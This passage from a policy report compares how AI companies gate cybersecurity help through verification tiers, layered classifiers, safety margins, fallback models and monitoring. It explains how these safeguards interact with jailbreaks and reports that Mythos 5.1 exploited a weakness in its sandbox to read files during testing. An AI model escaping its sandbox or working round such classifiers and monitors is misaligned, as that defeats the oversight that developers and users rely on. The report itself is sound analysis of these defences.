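| Extortion and denial-of-service attacks | Prohibited | Forbidden in every tier |

Some of the changes are hard to interpret because the two sets of rules have different purposes. The July list describes how the classifiers on one public model are meant to behave, while the October rules mainly describe what approved users can do with several models.

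Malware analysis is the clearest example. The first October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, warned that the classifiers on public models might interrupt this work and advised professionals to apply for access. The warning could reflect a new restriction or an admission that the classifiers make mistakes. The current version lists malware analysis under Defense Access, but that doesn't show that the work is restricted, because it also lists incident response, which the September system card still treats as benign. The rule on binaries may be part of the explanation, because analysts usually have only the compiled form of a piece of malware, and taking it apart looks a lot like searching a compiled program for flaws.

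Anthropic has also changed its wording on finding vulnerabilities. In the first October version, it told all users they could look for vulnerabilities "in your own source code". Its current list of tasks open to everyone instead mentions reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging security alerts. Anthropic may only have shortened the wording, since it is hard to review code for security without finding flaws in it.

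The published list of bans for approved users has become shorter. Under an earlier set of rules, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval lifted the blocks on high-risk work but never on prohibited work. This still applied in September, when Anthropic's email to a new member, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), ruled out command-and-control infrastructure, mass data exfiltration and ransomware.

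Anthropic now names six things it forbids in every tier: extortion, interfering in elections, destroying data or devices on a large scale, causing physical damage, knocking services offline, and any request that states a malicious purpose. Most of these are harms, whereas the July list was mostly techniques. Command and control, antivirus evasion and malware development no longer appear by name. Red Team Access covers "adversary emulation" and the development of offensive tools, which are difficult to do realistically without some of those techniques. Anthropic may therefore have opened part of the old prohibited category to approved testers. But it introduces the six bans with the word "including", so a technique that isn't listed may still be banned.

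Bug bounty hunters find flaws in exchange for rewards from software makers. In July, Anthropic put their work in the high-risk category and blocked it on Fable 5. They can now apply as individuals for Defense Access, which lets them confirm that a flaw is real but not develop exploits.

### Where OpenAI draws the line

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two levels of approved access that resemble Anthropic's lower two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security, and covers advanced vulnerability research, exploit development and authorized attacks on a client's systems.

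For users with Blue access, OpenAI removes the system that screens security requests to its general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model itself still refuses some of them, such as requests to penetration-test live systems. In one example from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's stored cookies, with or without Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, complied.

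OpenAI also measured how often its models responded to a set of advanced requests, which included bypassing logins and combining several flaws into one attack. Blue access made almost no difference for these requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

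The two companies agree on the main boundaries. Both include malware analysis in their first level of approved access and exploit development in the second. They differ somewhat on finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI lists it as a use for Blue, while Anthropic allows everyone to do it in source code. OpenAI's public models don't always refuse to look for flaws, but their screening sometimes interferes with defensive work. OpenAI set these boundaries in August 2026, a month before it released GPT-6 Astra.

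### Are system calls and memory operations restricted?

Neither company's published rules restrict code that makes system calls or manages memory as such. None of Anthropic's four categories refers to system calls, and memory comes up only under exploit development, which includes "memory-corruption work". Under these rules, a request for help with a device driver or a function that reserves memory counts as ordinary coding, although a classifier might still block it by mistake.

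A rule against particular system calls would also restrict much necessary software. A debugger, for example, has to stop another program and read and change its memory, which it does on Linux with a system call named ptrace. An intruder may use the same call to steal a password from a running program.

Language runtimes, which execute programs written in languages such as JavaScript, look even more suspicious. To make a web page run faster, a browser's JavaScript engine writes new machine instructions into memory while the page is open, then requests permission from the operating system to execute them. Some exploits need the same permission to run their own instructions. Antivirus tools inspect other programs' files and memory and intercept their calls, as spyware does, and they often have more privileges than the software they check.

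Such a rule would also miss many attacks. Command injection, which came first in MITRE's ranking, needs only a call that starts another program, not an unusual memory operation, and ordinary software makes that call constantly. Attackers could also evade the rule by requesting the calls in a forbidden combination one at a time.

A restriction based on a list of calls would cover even more code than the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software, which included Microsoft's Detours library. The Wassenaar definition at least depended on what the code did to a program's execution.

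### Limiting what code can do

System calls are much more useful for deciding what a running program may do. A sandbox sets such limits regardless of who wrote the program or what they intended. For example, the developer of an image viewer could use seccomp, the Linux feature that filters system calls, to let the part that reads image files use memory and return a picture, but block it from starting other programs or connecting to the network. If a malicious image took over that part, the operating system would refuse the forbidden calls.

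This works because the developer is writing a rule for one program and knows what that program needs. An image reader has no reason to start other programs, but a command shell does so all the time. An AI company asked for a few lines of code, however, often cannot tell which program the code will end up in.

A sandbox protects only the machines on which somebody has set one up, and it doesn't stop attackers from writing exploits on their own computers. On the machines it protects, it can limit the damage from an exploit no matter where the exploit came from. Gating can make exploits harder to obtain, but it doesn't protect against one that an attacker already has or has written with an open-weight model.

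But sandboxes have flaws too, and AI models are getting better at finding them. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model found a flaw that could let an attacker read and change memory inside a sandbox. Escaping the sandbox would generally take a second flaw, which the model also found. OpenAI reported both to Google. The sandbox made the attack harder but didn't stop a capable model, which is a reason to restrict help with sandbox escapes, as Anthropic does.

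The companies also use sandboxes to contain the models. OpenAI advises approved users to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to test the boundaries regularly. OpenAI's coding tool can check actions that need extra permissions before they run. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox and read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

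### One bug, from explanation to exploit

Suppose that a photo program has a flaw in the code that reads image files. Each file states how large the image is, and the program believes it. If the stated size is wrong, the program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. The maintainer has received a crash report and asks a public Claude model for help. Under the July categories and the later access rules, the requests might go as follows:

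1. The maintainer asks why the program crashes and how serious the problem is. This is debugging, which is benign.
2. The maintainer asks for a patch. Repairing an identified flaw is also benign, and so is rewriting the file reader in a safer language such as Rust.
3. The maintainer asks for an image that triggers the flaw, to check that the patch works. This is a proof of concept, which the July list doesn't mention by name. As a test of a repair, it resembles debugging. As a demonstration of a memory flaw, it resembles the early part of exploit development, which is high-risk. The closest published precedent is the demonstration that Anthropic called borderline, so a classifier might well block this request. Defense Access covers work to confirm that vulnerabilities are real.
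4. Someone asks for an image that makes the program run commands of the sender's choosing. This is exploit development, which is high-risk, and it requires Red Team Access.
5. Someone asks for help sending that image to strangers to install ransomware and demand money. This is prohibited, and no tier allows it.

If nobody had reported the crash, someone would first have had to find the flaw. Since September, the maintainer could have done this without approval by asking Fable 5.1 to search the source code. A customer with only the compiled program could not have asked the model to search it without approval, even to report the flaw to the maintainer.

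The third request is awkward for maintainers, who can get the patch without approval but may have to build the test image themselves or apply for access before they can confirm that the patch works.

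## Who can obtain the restricted help, and what must they prove?

Any adult with a paid account and a government ID can apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for fewer restrictions on defensive security work. Only organizations can apply for help writing exploits or attacking a client's network, and they must also supply evidence about their business, their testers and their own security. Both companies reserve their least restricted access for a smaller group, which they approve case by case.

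### OpenAI: from an identity check to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026. The company was running automated monitors on requests to GPT-5.3-Codex and acknowledged that these monitors might interfere with honest security work. Individuals could reduce this interference by passing an automated identity check. Researchers who wanted a more permissive model had to ask to join a separate, invite-only program.

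On April 14, OpenAI announced that it was adding tiers to the program and expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of its cyber-permissive models, which OpenAI trains to refuse fewer security requests. GPT-5.4-Cyber could also examine compiled programs for malware and flaws. For basic approval, individuals verified their identity on a website and companies went through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. They had to make a further request to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI offered first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

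In May, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When a user without approval asked for a proof of concept, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. A verified user got the proof of concept from the same model, but GPT-5.5 refused when that user asked to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the code for this and ran it against a local test server. When OpenAI improved GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, it again limited access at first, this time to about 30 partners, CyberMaterial reported.

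On August 10, OpenAI introduced its current tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for the cyber-permissive models, and said both were available to approved individuals and organizations. It has since closed Red to individual applicants, although a few people may still have access as an exception.

The newest cyber-permissive model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that researchers had used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of the flaws were new. OpenAI first offered it to a select group of Red customers and planned to include the rest within weeks. At the end of November, Red customers still needed separate approval to use it.

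The effect of Daybreak approval now depends on the model. In late November, OpenAI relaxed its safeguards for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, where relaxed safeguards require Red. On GPT-6 Astra, Blue users got fewer refusals only if their organization also had Red. An individual researcher with Blue approval therefore has the same safeguards on OpenAI's newest models as someone who never applied. OpenAI may narrow this gap. It was working on extending the relaxed safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to Blue customers, and Shao reported that it was opening an early test to more organizations and individual researchers.

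### Anthropic: from chosen partners to three tiers

Anthropic began with organizations it had picked itself. Under Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners for defensive work. Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the partners. Other security teams could apply to the first Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level of access. The program relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos.

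In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many in fields the first group had largely missed, such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release, so it planned to keep adding partners in the meantime.

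Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that corporate customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Customers choose the code and receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but they cannot give the model instructions, such as asking for an exploit. Anthropic considers direct access to the model the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer it. The scan still shows customers where the flaws are, so the arrangement depends on them scanning only code they own.

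On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing and its old verification program into its current three-tier program. Glasswing members were to move into the highest tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Every tier now includes Mythos, and Anthropic relaxes its safeguards further at each tier. At OpenAI, by contrast, moving from Blue to Red also gives customers access to different models.

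### What each tier requires

Much of what the companies ask for is meant to keep outsiders from taking over an approved account. A phishing-resistant login uses something like a physical security key, which does not work on a fake copy of the login page. An API key is a string of characters that lets a customer's software use the model, and anyone who copies the string can use it too. Anthropic sets these requirements:

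| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, imitating attackers, developing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
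| Approved users | No default limit for organizations; individual approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Photo ID, business details for organizations, description of the work | Also proof of the testing team's or firm's standing | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | Login with a second factor, API keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
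| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A security firm needs only one of these credentials in its own name: a testing accreditation, full membership in FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams), recent credit for a vulnerability in CVE (the public catalog of known flaws), or status as an organization that assigns CVE numbers.

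A company's in-house team must name its leader, give its approximate size, and show that the company runs a serious security program. Either a current security audit certificate or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year is enough to show this. The team must also show evidence of skill, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers sources it can check itself, such as public registries. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

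Security research has no single professional certificate, so Anthropic relies on credentials that the industry already used. These are harder to fake than a statement of good intentions, but a certificate in offensive security mainly shows that the holder knows how to break into systems. Evidence of honesty has to come from the background checks and the firm's reputation.

OpenAI publishes less about what counts as sufficient evidence, and its guidance gives no user limits or target review times:

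| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | Advanced vulnerability research and exploit development |
| Who may apply | Individuals aged 18 or over, businesses, governments | Businesses and other enterprise organizations | Red customers |
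| Evidence | Identity or business verification, description of the work | Separate eligibility review | Separate approval for the model |
| Security controls | For individuals, a physical security key and stricter account settings | Single sign-on | Single sign-on, and by default a list of approved network addresses for API use |

For an individual, the application works as follows, according to OpenAI:

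1. The applicant needs a paid plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords, login codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary account recovery by email.
2. The applicant registers at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key.
3. The applicant verifies their identity.
4. The applicant chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak.
5. OpenAI decides whether to grant access. Completing the other steps does not guarantee it.

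A business's owner or administrator applies for Blue, or asks the company's OpenAI representative about Red. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that Persona, an identity-verification company, may then check the business before OpenAI makes its own assessment. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That ability is harder to document than a name or an address.

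### Conditions on how people use the models

Besides checking identity, both companies set conditions on the login, the network, the data and the work. An identity check establishes who opened an account, but not who is using it a month later or what they are attacking.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened the login rules since their programs opened. In August, OpenAI told individual members that they would need hardware keys from September 1, and later gave existing members until October 1. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins for Defense Access from December 15, 2026, and will stop allowing long-lived API keys. Red Team and Specialized customers must already turn off API keys in Anthropic's developer console.

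The network rules limit where requests come from and where traffic can go. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, which makes a stolen key less useful to a thief elsewhere. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to control outgoing traffic from their own networks, which can also help contain a model that tries to reach systems outside the test.

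Anthropic enforces some of its conditions automatically. Its console counts everyone with access, including all administrators. If an organization exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it is back within the limit. A workspace also stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. But Anthropic asks the organization to attest that it has background checks and company-controlled devices.

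Data retention lets a developer check for misuse afterward by keeping records of a customer's requests and the model's answers. Many companies normally prefer an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic requires retention for everyone in its program, but organizations with an existing exemption may do internal work without it. It also plans to let eligible organizations keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI customers must request zero data retention separately, and Red customers who have it generally need an additional system called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

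Keeping records of requests is risky for security teams, because the requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. But without records, a developer would find it much harder to notice that a vetted customer, or someone using that customer's account, had started attacking others.

Anthropic also separates internal use, which is work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, from external use, which is work for customers. External use needs a second approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's own staff use Claude and give customers finished results they have reviewed. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model freely, because that would give the relaxed safeguards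 to people Anthropic had not vetted.

OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use and sends companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner program, which OpenAI is expanding gradually.

Finally, someone with authority over the target has to permit the attack. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that such a person authorizes each test in advance. OpenAI allows work only on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. These conditions matter most, but they are among the hardest to check. Neither company contacts the owner of each target as part of the application process. Monitoring may catch a tester who goes beyond the authorized scope. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay "within the scope that researchers set" (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*), but that training does not help if the researcher lies about the scope.

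### Three applicants under Anthropic's rules

A bug bounty hunter who works alone and subscribes to Claude Pro, one of Anthropic's paid plans for individuals, can apply for Defense Access by providing a passport or driver's license and describing the work. The hunter may also have to take a live selfie, and should hear back in about two days. Claims Journal reported in October that the tier was open to researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's current rules don't list such a record among the requirements for individuals.

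An independent bug bounty hunter's work counts as internal use, even though the software belongs to someone else. After approval, the hunter can use Mythos to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, though this costs extra on the Pro plan. If the software's maker wants a full exploit, the hunter must write it without Mythos's help, because exploit development requires Red Team Access, which individuals cannot apply for.

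Setting up a company might get around the problem. A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one recent CVE credit in its name, and Anthropic sets no minimum number of employees for this route. A one-person company would still need a business-level account and all the security controls for the tier. Anthropic also does not promise to approve everyone who meets the criteria.

A penetration-testing firm with five testers but no accreditation, FIRST membership or CVE credit has a longer application. It must have been registered as a business for at least a year, publish information about its services, and employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also provide a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. A firm that opened six months ago would fail even if its founders were highly experienced.

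If the five-person firm meets these conditions, it can apply for Red Team Access. If it qualifies for Defense Access, the lower tier, Anthropic will grant that while the review continues. The firm's clients cannot apply in its place, because Anthropic wants the testing firm itself to apply.

But Red Team Access alone covers only tests of the firm's own systems. To work for clients, the firm has to register its testing as a managed service, describe who operates the model and what clients receive, and have a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to review this second application in about a week. If the firm waits for Red Team Access before registering the service, the two target times total about three weeks, but Red Team reviews are currently taking longer than planned.

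The same firm would find OpenAI's rules harder to interpret. OpenAI lets Daybreak users test other people's systems with explicit permission, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use. A firm paid to test clients' networks seems to meet the first rule and break the second. OpenAI may intend such firms to use the partner program.

The right tier for a team that tests power-grid systems depends on its work. Most people who defend a grid need only Defense Access, and Anthropic warns that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify anyone for Specialized Access. An electricity company's in-house testers could apply for Red Team Access to attack the company's ordinary office network. They could cite a security obligation that regulators impose on their sector as evidence of a security program, and they would also need the company's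 entry in the sector's registry.

The team needs Specialized Access if it wants to attack the systems that control the grid itself. It has to show that it has permission to test them and explain which tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government and sets no deadline. Once approved, the organization can add up to 25 people, and Anthropic advises giving this access only to those whose work Red Team Access blocks. Even with Specialized Access, the team may not use Claude to cause physical damage. If the testers come from an outside company, they also need approval for external use.

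Electricity companies that mainly want to defend themselves have another source of help. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) started a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides the people who protect power grids, water systems and transportation networks with models, on-site engineers and research on threats.

### How far the two companies have converged

In April, OpenAI hoped to automate its access decisions with "clear, objective criteria", while Anthropic was choosing its Glasswing partners by how much harm an attack on them could do. A developer can check thousands of people's identities quickly, but learns little about their competence by doing so. Choosing partners by possible harm directs help first to where a break-in would hurt the most people, but leaves out capable defenders whose software is less widely used.

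Since then, Anthropic has made its criteria much more public. Anyone can now apply for its first tier, and its list of evidence for Red Team Access is more specific than anything OpenAI publishes about Daybreak Red. A testing firm can make a reasonable guess from Anthropic's rules about whether it qualifies.

OpenAI has become more selective about who can use its strongest cyber models. Organizations need separate approval for Red and another approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen the security of others. Anthropic used a similar standard for Glasswing, and IAPS had recommended giving priority to defenders that many other people depend on.

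OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs became similar as OpenAI's models grew more dangerous and Anthropic's safeguards improved. Both now let individuals apply for defensive access, limit exploit development to organizations, and review applicants more closely for the highest level of access. Neither company has clearly abandoned its original position, since OpenAI had already said in April that its more permissive models would need more restrictive deployment, and Anthropic always described the small Glasswing group as temporary.

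Anthropic began with a few dozen chosen organizations, but it now offers approved individual researchers its strongest model with relaxed safeguards for defensive work. OpenAI began with individuals, but a person with Blue approval gets only the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google launched its equivalent, the Fairwind Program, on September 2. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reported that the program had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, critical infrastructure and the technology platforms that many others build on. Partners received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialized security model, and CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes and checks patches. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with publicly available models. Shao reported that by November Google had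 also begun offering vetted defenders its more powerful Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

Google's conditions are similar to those of the other two companies. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google examines an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners must use phishing-resistant logins, limit access to their internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams, and track which employees use the model. They may not share or resell access. Permitted work includes authorized attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defense or academic research. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud representatives, and Google describes no separate application for individuals.

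Microsoft was in the first Glasswing group, and customers who use Claude through its Foundry cloud service can apply for any of Anthropic's three tiers. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service carries Daybreak, but customers still need OpenAI's approval. Anthropic's tiers are harder to get on Bedrock because it does not yet let people at Anthropic review the requests that automated systems flag. For now, only organizations that already have an exemption from data retention can use Anthropic's program there.

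## How does a system decide which requests to block?

OpenAI and Anthropic use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to decline some requests, run separate classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and check account activity afterward for signs of misuse. Anthropic calls this "defense in depth", as does OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. An attacker has to get past every layer, but each layer can also stop an honest user by mistake.

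### One request through the layers

Suppose a maintainer who has repaired a photo program asks GPT-5.6 Sol for an image that would have crashed the old version. The first safeguard is refusal training, which OpenAI completed before the request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), company policy lets the model help with debugging, security education and human-directed searches for flaws. It forbids building advanced malware for indiscriminate use, and long automated attacks on other people's live systems. A test image is closer to debugging, so the model would probably agree to make it.

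Other systems check the conversation as the model answers. OpenAI introduced one such system with GPT-5.6. It uses classifiers that examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word. If their pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes or stops the answer. OpenAI has to train the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

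Messages go through two stages of checks. A fast classifier checks only whether the topic is a sensitive one, such as cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model called a safety reasoner compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A conversation about a memory error would probably reach the second stage, which could either allow or block the test image.

For users without approval, these outer checks are stricter than the model's own training. They also block large-scale automated searches for flaws and the development of exploit chains, which combine several flaws into one attack.

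If the maintainer asks Claude Fable 5.2 instead, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and Claude's memory of earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A crash report or an old exploit in the program's test folder could therefore trigger a block even if the maintainer's own message was harmless.

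### Fallback to a weaker model

When the classifiers block a cybersecurity request to Fable, Anthropic's apps normally send it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger another block because the original request is still in the conversation.

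Developers who connect their own software to Claude have to set up fallback themselves. Otherwise, a blocked request returns only a notice that the model has stopped. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, choose whether to retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

Fallback gives the user some help while withholding the strongest model's skills. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much performance users lose.

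Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That figure covers biology and chemistry as well as security, and it includes correct blocks. People who do security work can expect a much higher rate, and Anthropic still warns them of "high fallback rates" on all its Fable models.

Anthropic blocks less on its somewhat weaker models. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists exploit generation, penetration testing and searching compiled programs for flaws as requests that may fall back to Opus 4.8. Most other requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 should go through.

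### After the answer

Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Forrester reports that since Fable 5 launched, Anthropic has kept all of the model's traffic for 30 days and analyzes patterns of misuse after the fact. At OpenAI, an account that reaches a risk threshold goes to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban it. A company that has built a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each customer's requests so OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the rest.

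An account's history can also affect what the model itself refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training that lets the company make Astra more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The model refuses a broader range of dual-use work for these users.

Another Astra monitor can interrupt honest work. It checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its authority. When it finds them, a user in ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but software connected directly to the model stops. OpenAI warned that these interruptions could affect long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

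Approval relaxes only some of these layers. Daybreak Blue, for example, left GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal training in place, and OpenAI continues to monitor approved users. Anthropic tells members of its program to expect some mistaken refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

### The safety margin

A classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the system blocks requests that score above a cutoff the developer chooses. Anthropic wants to block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones. Because the classifier makes mistakes, Anthropic sets the cutoff lower than blocking those requests would otherwise require. The additional requests this blocks are called the safety margin, and they include much of the low-risk dual-use category and some work that Anthropic considers benign.

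Blocking a margin of less dangerous requests also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behavior that the classifiers would normally block. If the margin is wide, a minor jailbreak may unlock only something inside it, such as a routine security check. Getting help with exploit development then takes a more powerful jailbreak, which is harder to find.

Anthropic made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. A missed attack could therefore do more damage than before. Anthropic expected the extra blocks to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone. According to The Hacker News (2026), it also tuned the safeguards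 conservatively so that it could release the model quickly.

In an internal test at launch, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, though nobody in that test tried to evade them. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message requests. These are good results against known methods, but they don't measure how much legitimate work the same settings blocked.

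Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cybersecurity classifiers make more false alarms than some of its others. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it only in the areas where its classifiers make the fewest false alarms. In September 2026 those areas were biology, the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not cybersecurity.

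Anthropic can move the cutoff in either direction. A classifier it retrained in June blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company later revised Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer benign requests.

### What the completion rates measure

By August 2026, many defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing logins, is called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The table sets the results that OpenAI reported beside what the company had changed in each case:

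| Model and access | What OpenAI changed | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Removed the outer cyber screening | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained an earlier model to refuse less security work | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained GPT-5.6 Sol further on security work and to refuse less of it | 95.0% |

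Removing the outer classifiers raised the number of requests that got through from three in 200 to four, because the model still refused nearly all the others. On requests like these, refusal training alone was enough to stop an ordinary user who simply asked.

The outer classifiers matter more when somebody gets past that training. OpenAI ran an automated search for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, and tested the best one it found on a set of security tasks called CyberGym. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without a jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none. That last result covers only one jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about, so it does not show how well the safeguards would work against a new one.

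OpenAI has since put more work into the model's own refusals. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap may come from how OpenAI builds such tests. According to Astra's system card, the company generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by attacking earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* concluded from the completion rates that GPT-5.6-Cyber differed from Sol mainly in compliance, not intelligence. OpenAI's other tests mostly support this. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, but Sol was better at finding flaws and writing reports on them. Sol with Blue access also did best in the standard version of ExploitBench, where a model must turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine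 into a full exploit.

Under Blue, Sol refused almost every request in the completion test but was willing to write exploits for ExploitBench. The wording and setting of a request apparently make a large difference, so the 2.0% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all exploit work that Sol will do for a Blue user.

The completion rate also counts answers whether or not they are correct. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* describes it as a measure of how often a model agrees to handle a request. A model that answered every request with a broken exploit could score 100%. A high score is not necessarily good, because a model should refuse some requests for attack tools.

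The test set is private, so outsiders cannot run it on other companies' models or check whether its requests resemble a security team's normal work. OpenAI named only some of the categories and showed a few sample prompts. The difference between 2.0% and 95.0% is far too large to result from how the requests happened to be worded, but the half-point difference between ordinary and Blue access could easily change with another set of requests.

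### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

If attacks are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. A stricter setting would detect 99.9% of the malicious requests but wrongly block 2% of the harmless ones.

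| | 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 99.9% detection, 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 99 | 99.9 |
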